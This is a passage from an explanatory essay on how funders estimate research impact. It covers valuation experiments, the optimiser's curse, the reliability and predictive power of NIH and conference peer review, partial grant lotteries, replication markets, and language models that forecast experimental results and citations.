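The model also shows that advising a funder can do more good when its current programmes are less cost-effective. Moving $1 million from programmes that cost $20 per DALY averted to ones that cost $10 averts an extra 50,000 DALYs, while moving it from $6 programmes to $5 ones averts only about 33,000 more.

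In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (2021), Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute tried to value finished work. He estimated the impact of ten prize-winning posts from the EA Forum, and often of the projects they described. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. His unit was the "quality-adjusted research paper", equal to one particularly valuable paper. A fairly valuable paper was worth about 0.1 units, an excellent blog post 0.01, and Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory more than 1,000. He had used much the same scale in *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work* (2020).

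Sempere divided the credit for each benefit among the people whose participation was necessary, to avoid counting the same benefit several times. For example, he estimated that one campaign to obtain matching donations from Facebook raised $390,000 to $530,000 that charities would not otherwise have received, and credited the organisers with $130,000 to $230,000. Dividing credit this way would also prevent double counting in the REF's impact case studies.

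That estimate was relatively precise because the campaign had records of donations and a survey of donors. Sempere's 80% interval for the donations caused by a 200-person conference in Boston was $100 to $350,000. He attributes this range to inputs pulled "out of thin air". He estimated that a hiring round had a negative impact, because it took up applicants' time and neither job offer worked out. All these projects had already finished, so estimates made before they started would presumably have been more uncertain.

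One person's estimates can't show how much people disagree. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Shannon's paper. They used an app to compare two documents at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each spent one to two hours on the task.

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one was than another. One researcher valued the best document about 100,000 times as highly as the worst, while another put the ratio at about four trillion. Individual researchers' answers were also inconsistent. One researcher's answers to three comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33.

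Gavin Leech, whose estimates spanned the widest range, defended valuing the book *Superintelligence* at a hundred billion times a short wiki entry. He argued that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered an issue over 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Each factor may be defensible, but the product is reliable only if all three are accurate and don't overlap. Some of the disagreement arose because several participants were unsure what "value" meant in the question.

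Sempere had hoped to use the combined answers as a standard for judging new projects, but became more sceptical after seeing them. The participants' similar rankings are still useful, because a funder choosing between projects that cost the same needs only their order. But if one project costs ten times as much as another, the funder has to know whether it is more than ten times as valuable. Sempere proposes that participants first revise their answers until they are consistent, then discuss their reasons with each other, and only then combine the results. He also changed the app to accept ranges instead of single numbers. Jonas Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* covers the statistics of turning such comparisons into values.

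### False precision and the optimiser's curse

The estimate of £1.8 million is the product of four guesses, and a range shows that uncertainty where a single figure hides it. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be about nine times too high or too low. The nurse-call trial would then be worth anywhere from £200,000 to £16 million. If the same optimistic person made all four guesses, the errors may all be in the same direction, and the product could be 81 times too high. It often helps to report the break-even point as well, because a funder can judge whether a rival is likely to be more than a year behind without believing any exact figure for the trial's value.

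Choosing the project with the highest estimate introduces an error that ranges don't correct. If 100 projects are all worth exactly 10, and an evaluator's estimates are typically off by 5 in either direction, the highest estimate will be around 22, and a funder who picks that project will be disappointed. The evaluator is right on average across all the projects, but the one with the highest estimate is likely to be one she overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Researchers face the same problem when they choose the most promising of their own ideas.

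The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and to move it further if it is less reliable:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the projects' true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. Suppose the average is 10 and s is 5. A speculative project has an estimate of 25 with e = 5, so w is 0.5 and the adjusted estimate is 17.5. A better-understood project has an estimate of 20 with e = 2, so w is 0.86 and the adjusted estimate is 18.6. The funder should choose the second project, although its original estimate was lower.

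When impact is heavy-tailed, applying the formula to the logarithm of the value makes more sense. With w = 0.5, a project that looks 100 times as valuable as a typical one gets a median estimate of 10 times the typical value, which is still a strong reason to fund it.

Nobody knows s and e exactly, but a funder can estimate w by asking two people to separately value the same set of projects. If their errors are equally large and unrelated, the correlation between their estimates equals w. If both people believe the same overconfident proposals, the correlation will be higher than w, and the funder will adjust the estimates too little.

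## Having experts rank proposals

Few funders multiply out estimates in this way, and most rely on peer review. Because several people score the same proposal, a funder can easily check whether they agree. Checking whether they are right is much harder, since the funder has to find out what the projects achieved. Agreement alone is weak evidence that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly if both selected papers by their number of references.

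### From scores to a funding line

NIH assigns up to three committee members to read each application closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The committee sets aside the worst-scoring 40–50% of applications without discussing them. For the rest, the assigned reviewers present their views, the committee discusses the application, and every member scores it anonymously. NIH averages these scores and converts the average into a percentile rank among that committee's applications, where lower is better. An institute's funding line is the highest percentile it can afford to fund.

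The funding line is rarely worse than the 20th percentile and has been close to the 10th at some institutes, according to *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016). Institutes can make exceptions, and 13% of the standard research grants that NIH funded between 2003 and 2007 had scores worse than the line.

A single vote can decide whether an application near the funding line is funded. Suppose 20 members vote, one application averages 2.4, another averages 2.5, and the institute can afford only one. If one member had given the first application a 4 instead of a 2, the two would have tied.

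### Do reviewers agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. A reliability of 1 means reviewers always agree, and 0 means that knowing one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites studies that put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 in medical research, though two other studies found higher agreement.

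Averaging several reviewers helps, because their errors partly cancel. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of n reviewers has

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, three reviewers reach only 0.43. It would take twelve to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

The most pessimistic result comes from a 2018 study in *PNAS* by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, who recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They estimated a reliability of zero. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* explains that each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they listed more weaknesses. But reviewers differed in how they converted weaknesses into scores, so the same list might earn a 2 from one person and a 5 from another.

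Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but it didn't make different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before the panels met, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards it was 0.67 within each panel, but −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same applications.

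The estimate of zero is easy to misread because NIH had already funded all 25 applications, and reliability depends on how much the applications differ in quality. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across all applications and reviewers' errors have a variance of 2. Reliability is then 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.33. If the variance in quality among the funded applications is only 0.1, reliability among them falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 2), or 0.05, even though the reviewers' errors are no larger.

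Real data show the same effect. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, including weak ones, a single reviewer had a reliability of 0.34 and the average of three had 0.61. When the calculation covered only the best-scoring two thirds, the estimated reliability dropped to zero. So reviewers agree to some extent about which applications are weak, but a funder that can pay for only one application in seven needs them to agree about which of the good ones are best.

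A narrow range of quality may not fully explain the low agreement, though. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had turned down, and agreement was still low on every criterion NIH uses.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Expertise made no difference to how often pairs agreed. Some of the gap may arise simply because reviewers rate few applications as fundable. If each reviewer picked one application in five at random, a second reviewer would agree with 80% of the first reviewer's rejections but only 20% of the recommendations.

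*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the causes of disagreement, covering 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder could correct little of it by adjusting each reviewer's scores for harshness. About 24% came from some applications dividing reviewers more than others, and 55% was unexplained. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but specialists agreed slightly less. The researchers conclude that clearer criteria might help a little but that training reviewers probably won't.

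Some disagreement among reviewers is useful. A statistician and a clinician may notice different problems in the same trial, and if reviewers always agreed, there would be little reason to have more than one. But the decision on a proposal may then depend on whether it goes to two statisticians or two clinicians.

### Two committees, the same papers

Reliability doesn't directly measure how many decisions would change if other people made them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. These were finished papers, so the reviewers had an easier task than a grant panel, which has to imagine the results.

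Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, when they chaired the conference's programme. Two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee would therefore have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Some of the disagreements were over papers that the person responsible for the decision had marked as ones that could go either way. Counting those as agreements lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But on 24 papers, the committees reached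 opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

The 2021 data also show what would happen if the conference accepted fewer or more papers.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (only papers chosen for talks or special mention) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (actual rate) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
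| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

At the strictest setting, one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three were the same. The committees agreed on the very best papers only slightly more often than they would have by chance. This is a problem for funders, because many accept about one proposal in ten, and most of the value may lie in the top few. However, the choice of papers for talks also depended on whether they would interest a broad audience, so it may have been more subjective than an ordinary judgment of quality.

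Authors aren't better at judging their own papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time. The typical author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% were accepted.

The two NeurIPS experiments show no clear change in how arbitrary review is, even as conferences have grown and recruited less experienced reviewers, but the 2014 experiment was small. In the preprint *The Review Lottery*, independent researcher Huang (2026) uses published scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The estimates range from 20% to 25% between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend, while submissions grew 24-fold. They are probably somewhat low, because the same method gave 21.9% for conditions like those at NeurIPS in 2021, where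 the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors hadn't withdrawn.

Unreliable scores limit how well a panel can predict impact. Unless reviewers' errors correlate with later impact, the correlation between scores and impact can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. That maximum is 0.78 for a reliability of 0.61, and 0.45 for a reliability of 0.2. The actual correlation could be far lower.

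### Do better scores predict better results?

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of how well reviewers' scores predict a grant's results. They followed 137,215 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, counting the papers that acknowledged each grant, the citations to those papers, and the patents that resulted from the work. They compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, degrees, experience and institution. Otherwise, reviewers who simply favored famous applicants would look like good forecasters.

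After adjusting for the applicant's record, a score that was one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%. The gap in citations was about 20% before the adjustments, so about three quarters of it remained. Reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from the applicants' CVs.

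Fang and colleagues then reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since applications with worse scores would rarely get funded now. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. Someone using the scores to tell a grant in the more productive half from one in the less productive half would be right about 54% of the time. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better received significantly more citations than the others, but scores from 3 to 20 were almost useless. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no cited work.

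Both readings are correct, because the average difference between grants with better and worse scores can be large relative to the overall average but small relative to the variation among individual grants. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each extra percentile point went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so grants ten points apart differed by 96 citations on average. That is a third of the average of 291 citations per grant in Li and Agha's data. But the standard deviation was 574, and half of the grants received 116 citations or fewer. A gap of 96 is easy to detect across 100,000 grants, but it barely helps predict which of two particular grants will do better. An agency that funds thousands of grants a year therefore still gains from following the scores, even though an applicant who just missed the funding line has good reason to feel unlucky.

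Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, suspects that the two teams' results differ mainly because Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, where a few enormously cited grants dominate, while Li and Agha compared percentage differences. He prefers Li and Agha's method for data this skewed, but thinks both analyses show that the scores are only modestly informative. In Li and Agha's data, a proposal with a top score was twice as likely to lead to a one-in-a-thousand paper as one at the 10th percentile. If reviewers were really accurate, Clancy would expect it to be more like ten times as likely.

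Fang and colleagues also say that some of the correlation may be spurious. Citations per paper have risen over the decades and funding lines have become stricter, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. This could affect their analysis, which didn't adjust for the year of the award, but not Li and Agha's, which compared only grants from the same year.

Restricting the analysis to well-scored grants lowers the correlation, for the same reason that it lowered reliability in the *PNAS* study. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09 within the top fifth. Nobody knows whether the same straight-line relationship holds for all applicants, but if it does, and scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among all applicants would be about 0.19. Under the selection model used earlier for weak predictions, that would give the top tenth of proposals about 1.6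 times the impact of proposals chosen at random.

Studies of single NIH institutes have mostly found no link between review scores and a grant's later output. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,492 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that found no correlation between percentile and either publications or citations, even after adjusting for many other variables. An analysis of more than 400 renewed grants from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences found no correlation with publications, and a study of National Institute of Mental Health grants also found no association. A sample of 400 is too small to detect a correlation of 0.09 reliably, but 1,492 should usually be enough, so the heart institute's result suggests that scores predicted less there than across NIH as a whole. Some of these studies may also have found no correlation because they divided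 citations by grant size, which can make a correlation disappear, as noted earlier.

### The proposals that nobody funded

These studies all cover only grants that NIH funded. They can show whether the best-scored grants did better than the others, but not whether the panels rejected even better proposals. That would require knowing what the rejected proposals would have achieved with the money. Most rejected applicants never do the project, or do a smaller version with other funds. If their work then turns out worse, the lack of money may be the reason.

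A rare exception came in 2009, when the US government's stimulus bill gave NIH extra money and NIH spent $1.7 billion of it on projects it would normally have rejected. Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim that compared these projects with normally funded ones. The normally funded projects produced 13% more publications. They had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5% in the study, versus 4% for the stimulus projects.

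So the panels had put the better projects above the line on average, but the projects below it still had considerable value. The comparison covers all the proposals on each side, including the ones that reviewers liked best, so the difference was presumably smaller between proposals just above and just below the line.

Conferences and journals offer more evidence, because researchers usually publish a rejected paper somewhere else. Cortes and Lawrence went back to the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

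Reviewers also answered a question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that other researchers cite clear papers more.

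Journals show a similar pattern. Clancy reports that Card and DellaVigna tracked about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals and found that, even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. But a smaller study by Siler, Lee and Bero found that three leading medical journals had rejected the 14 papers that later became the most cited. These journals reject most of what they receive, so even a fairly good judge would reject many future successes.

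### Novel proposals and nearby experts

Random errors in experts' rankings make a funder's spending somewhat less efficient, but a consistent bias could keep a whole kind of research from getting money, and a larger panel would not remove that bias.

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues looked for such errors by running a real competition for medical research grants at a leading American research university. They randomly matched evaluators with proposals, which gave them 2,130 pairs. Funders normally choose reviewers for their expertise, so without random matching, a difference between close and distant reviewers could reflect the proposals each group received.

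Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own area of expertise. The second result is the opposite of what one would expect if experts mainly used their scores to send money to their own field. A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject well notice more of a proposal's problems. If so, proposals read by outsiders get an unfair advantage over those read by specialists, and the specialists' lower scores may be more accurate.

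The result on novelty doesn't prove that reviewers are wrong either, because novel projects may fail more often. But reviewers may still mark down risk more than they should. Suppose a conventional project has an 80% chance of producing something worth 5, and a novel one has a 10% chance of producing something worth 100. The novel project is worth 10 on average and the conventional one 4, but a reviewer who asks mainly whether a project will work prefers the conventional one.

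Averaging the scores adds to the problem. On NIH's scale, where 1 is the best score, a proposal that gets two 1s and a 6 averages 2.7 and loses to one that gets three 2s. In Huang's analysis of ICLR, papers with more divided scores were slightly less likely to be accepted than others with the same average, so disagreement itself may count against a paper.

However, Li and Agha found that NIH scores were most informative about the most-cited papers, where one would expect the penalty for novelty to do the most damage. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%, a larger drop than for citations in general. But the panels may have rejected the most novel proposals, which would have kept them out of the data.

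### Drawing lots among the good proposals

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and chance decides among the rest. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that NIH choose among these at random or by its own priorities. By then, New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for one type of grant. Pier and her co-authors also recommend a lottery after reviewers have eliminated the weaker proposals, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

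The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a random draw only for proposals near the funding line. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank and a range of ranks consistent with the scores. The range is wider when reviewers disagree. The foundation funds a proposal if its whole range is above the line and rejects it if the whole range is below. Proposals whose range overlaps the line can go into the draw.

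Suppose 100 people apply for 30 grants. If 20 proposals are clearly above the funding line and another 25 have uncertainty ranges that overlap it, the foundation funds the 20 and picks 10 of the 25 by lottery, so each of the 25 has a 40% chance. Under an ordinary ranking, the foundation would have chosen 10 of the 25 based on differences that another panel might have reversed.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, relies more on chance. In 2022 it began a trial with its small research grants in which reviewers decide only whether a proposal is good enough, and the Academy draws lots among those that are. It has reported that a more diverse group of researchers won grants after the change. A draw can't favour well-known universities, and people who expected reviewers to overlook them may be more willing to apply. We can't tell from the list of winners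 whether the research is better or worse.

A scheme in Hamburg draws lots before anyone reviews the proposals, so reviewers read only the ones drawn. Its main attraction is that it saves work. If 200 people apply for 10 grants and the funder draws 40 applications for review, reviewers have 80% less to read. If applicants write a full proposal only after the draw, the 160 who aren't drawn don't have to write one.

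The drawback is that the best proposal has an 80% chance of never being read. This matters more the better reviewers can predict impact. In the selection model used earlier, choosing 10 from the 40 instead of from all 200 would reduce the average impact of the funded projects by about 11% if scores had a correlation of 0.1 with impact, and by about 29% if the correlation were 0.3. Much less impact is lost if the draw includes only proposals that reviewers can't separate. In the Swiss example, if scores still had a correlation of 0.1 with impact among the 25 borderline proposals, ranking them instead of drawing lots would raise the average impact of those ten grants by about 15%, and the other 20 grants would be the same either way. If the correlation within that group were zero, the draw wouldn't reduce average impact.

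An objection to all these schemes is that a random draw selects projects without regard to how they fit with existing knowledge. People working on Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle choose the next piece by looking at the ones already in place. A draw might pick three proposals that answer the same question and leave out the one that would have connected their results.

The usual reply is that reviewers judge this fit before the draw and have already rejected proposals that make no sense given what the field knows. If one of the remaining proposals clearly fit much better than the others, they would have scored it higher and it wouldn't be in the draw. This reply works for the Swiss rule, but not for the Hamburg scheme, which draws lots before anyone has judged the proposals. It also leaves the problem of duplicates, although funders that rank proposals one at a time have the same problem. Either kind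 of funder can group similar proposals and limit how many it funds from each group. Judging projects by their fit with existing knowledge may also be partly why highly novel proposals get low scores.

A lottery can also supply the evidence that studies of NIH grants lack. In a large draw, chance makes the winners and losers alike on average, so a later difference in their output shows the effect of the funding. If the funder keeps the reviewers' scores for everyone in the draw, it can check whether higher-scoring winners did better than lower-scoring ones. To learn whether its panels reject good work, a funder could include a few proposals from well below the funding cutoff.

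## Predicting results and impact with markets and AI models

Funders would have less reason to award grants by lottery if they could predict impact better than review panels do. Researchers have tried betting markets and, more recently, AI language models, and some report accuracy of 70–80% or more.

These figures are hard to compare because they are for predictions of different things. Some predictions are about results, either whether a finding will replicate (hold up when other researchers repeat the study) or whether a new experiment will work. Others are about how many citations a paper will get. Funders mostly want to know how useful the work will be, which is different from both. An experiment that checks something well known has an easily predicted result but is rarely useful, and a flawed paper can collect many citations from its critics. None of the systems below predicts usefulness,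 although one tries to match experts' opinion of a paper's quality.

### Betting on replications

Replication markets predate the AI models. Before a team repeats a published study, other researchers trade contracts that pay $1 if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the finding has a 60% chance of replicating will buy at 40 cents, because she expects to gain 20 cents per contract, and her purchases push the price up. The organisers treat the final price as the group's estimate of that chance.

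In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 replications from four such projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the findings replicated, and the final market price was on the correct side of 50 cents 73% of the time. The traders' average answer in a survey before trading was right 71% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from asking many informed people and little from the trading itself.

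A prediction market also needs an outcome that will settle the bets soon. A replication due to finish next year provides one, but people betting on the medical benefits of basic research might wait decades to be paid.

### Forecasting experiments in social science

Language models can forecast the results of some experiments about as well as groups of people can, as Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues showed in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In such experiments, researchers show people different messages and compare their answers to the same questions. The team gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a description of an imaginary respondent and one of the messages, then asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for a representative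 mix of respondents and compared the average simulated answers to each message.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments that hadn't been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the answers. The correlation was lower in 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, but it was lower for pooled expert forecasts too.

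The model was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A researcher choosing between two messages can ignore this error, but one who relied on the forecast to plan a trial would recruit only about a quarter of the people she needs, because the required number of participants is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. Bickley also notes that averaging the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

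A harder test will start in December 2026, when The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* opens. Entrants will receive the pre-analysis plans of social science trials that are still running. Researchers use these plans to state in advance what they will measure and how. Entrants will have until March 2027 to submit a probability distribution for each outcome. The organisers will drop any trial whose results come out before the deadline and score the rest as results arrive, until December 2027. The dates are provisional. The pilot offers $500,000 in prizes, divided between a contest open to any method and one for methods that others can reproduce. No model can have seen the results, because they won't exist when entrants make their forecasts. The scoring also reflects how well forecasters judge their own uncertainty, so a model that confidently predicts effects twice their true size should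 do badly.

### Which of two AI ideas will work?

The design of a test has a large effect on the score. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that language models identified the real results of neuroscience studies 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. But the task was to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call this easy, because even a small model exceeds 80% after some training. In their own test, the predictor sees two ideas and no results. They built it as follows:

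1. They collected papers from AI conferences and had a language model extract pairs of ideas that the same paper had compared, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The better idea is the one that won on more benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance. Students checked the test pairs against the papers.
2. They separated past from future. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. Another 6,000 pairs of older ideas served for training.
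3. For each pair, the system searches for earlier papers on similar ideas or on parts of the new one, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones.
4. They trained GPT-4.1 to predict the winner from the research goal, the two ideas and these summaries.

The trained system was right on 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 with the same literature search but no training scored about 52%. In a test on 600 pairs, the search helped the untrained model only when it included summaries of whole papers. The model scored 53% with those summaries, 39% with abstracts and 42% with no search.

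This scoring is stricter than ordinary pairwise accuracy. Language models often favour the first idea they are shown, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, while always choosing the longer description might score 50%. An untrained model's 52% may therefore reflect some predictive ability, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing.

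They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that works on language models, and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). With only 45 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap of 16 points has a standard error of about 10, so it could well be due to chance. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than someone would spend before committing months of work. Still, they did no better than random guessing, which is a bad sign for anyone who relies on quick expert judgement of ideas.

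The system may have learned shortcuts, such as favouring more complicated ideas. To check, Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might sway the system, and tested 289 of them. The system was right 81% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature, and 69% of the time when the losing idea did. Such shortcuts probably explain some, but not most, of the system's 77% overall accuracy.

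In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, and used 869 pairs for testing. A small model scored 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The table shows the scores by the gap between the two ideas, in standard deviations of that leaderboard's results.

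| Test pairs | Small trained model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of about 1 standard deviation | 71% | 62% |
| Gap of about 2 | 86% | 61% |
| Gap of about 3 | 85% | 56% |
| Fields other than language processing, 2024 onwards | 46% | 46% |

The trained model is most accurate when one idea is much better than the other, which is also when a wrong choice does the most harm. But its advantage over GPT-5 disappeared in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecules' properties. Another version of the small model scored 67.5% on the test pairs that Wen and colleagues built, so some of what it learned transfers.

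The 77.1% is also weaker evidence of foresight than Wen and colleagues' 77%. Mule and colleagues divided the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the model could learn which techniques won in 2021 from other papers of 2021. A forecaster in 2020 would not have had those papers. Newer ideas also usually beat older ones, and most of the trained versions relied on this when the gap was large. One version began to produce justifications that called an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. This shortcut does not help a funder compare two new proposals.

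### Predicting citations

The same method works for citations, which exist for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 training pairs of preprints from the same subfield and about the same date. In each pair, one preprint had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks one. Training rewards it for picking the paper with more citations.

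On 1,000 test pairs, Scientific Judge scored 82.7%, again counting only answers that were right in both orders. Its base model had scored 69.7%, so the training clearly helped. But GPT-5.4, a much more general model without this training, scored 81.6%, a difference of about one standard error. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, with 87.5% to Scientific Judge's 83.5%, possibly because 83% of the training pairs came from physics.

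The test pairs were easier than most choices between papers, because one paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other, and at least twice as many. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) helps to show how much this matters. Its model predicts citations from a paper's title, abstract and date. For papers published in early 2021, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations after five years. If predictions and the logarithm of citations both follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would pick the more-cited of two random papers about 72% of the time, and about 88% of the time if tested only on the third of pairs with the widest gaps.

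So Scientific Judge's higher percentage doesn't show that it predicts better than MIRAI. Nor can we conclude that MIRAI is better, because its test mixed fields, and a model can do fairly well on such a test just by recognising which fields cite a lot. MIRAI did worse, with a correlation of 0.47, at predicting PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential papers.

Reviewers have already removed the weak proposals from a funder's shortlist, so it contains few easy pairs. Accuracy would be lower there than on these tests, just as review scores predict less among funded grants than among all applications.

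Scores can also be too high because of leakage, when a model's training data includes the answer it is supposed to predict. The training data of a 2025 language model may include hundreds of papers that praise a famous paper from 2021. Li and Jacobson trained MIRAI only on citations visible by 2021, but the language model that turns each abstract into numbers for MIRAI is more recent, so some later information may have leaked in.

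Tong and colleagues tested for leakage with 904 pairs of papers from 2025, and Scientific Judge scored 83.1%. It still improved on the untrained models when they used only papers published after those models were released. This is good evidence that the system can predict citations it hasn't seen. But they counted these citations in July 2026, at most a year and a half after publication, and early citations don't reliably predict a paper's long-term total.

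Training raised Scientific Judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points even when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same professor or papers on similar topics. Its predictions therefore don't depend entirely on recognising famous authors or popular subjects.

### Surprise and expert opinion

Some of the most important papers may look unpromising to a system that has learned what usually gets cited. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, therefore measured how much an abstract surprises a language model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how improbable it found the words that actually came:

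perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. An abstract full of predictable phrases and claims has low perplexity.

Zhang and Evans calculated the perplexity of more than two million papers that appeared soon after five models had finished training. In the sciences, papers with high perplexity attracted fewer citations at first and appeared in a wider range of journals, from obscure to prestigious. Award-winning papers had higher perplexity on average. Reviewers disagreed more about conference papers with high perplexity, but only for some of the models. In the humanities the pattern was reversed, and the least surprising work was the most celebrated.

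Perplexity is of little use for ranking papers by quality, since its correlation with average review ratings was as low as 0.03. It is more useful as a sign that a paper could turn out either very well or very badly. When impact is heavy-tailed, a funder may want some projects like that. Surprising papers were more likely to have support from DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research, and less likely to have support from NIH.

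The QED Score predicts expert opinion. Oded Rechavi, a molecular biologist at Tel Aviv University, developed it with his company, QED Science. An AI system rates how original and valid a preprint's findings are, without information about who wrote it. The Scientist reports that the company scored 57,455 biology preprints from one year, a task that would have taken human reviewers more than a million hours.

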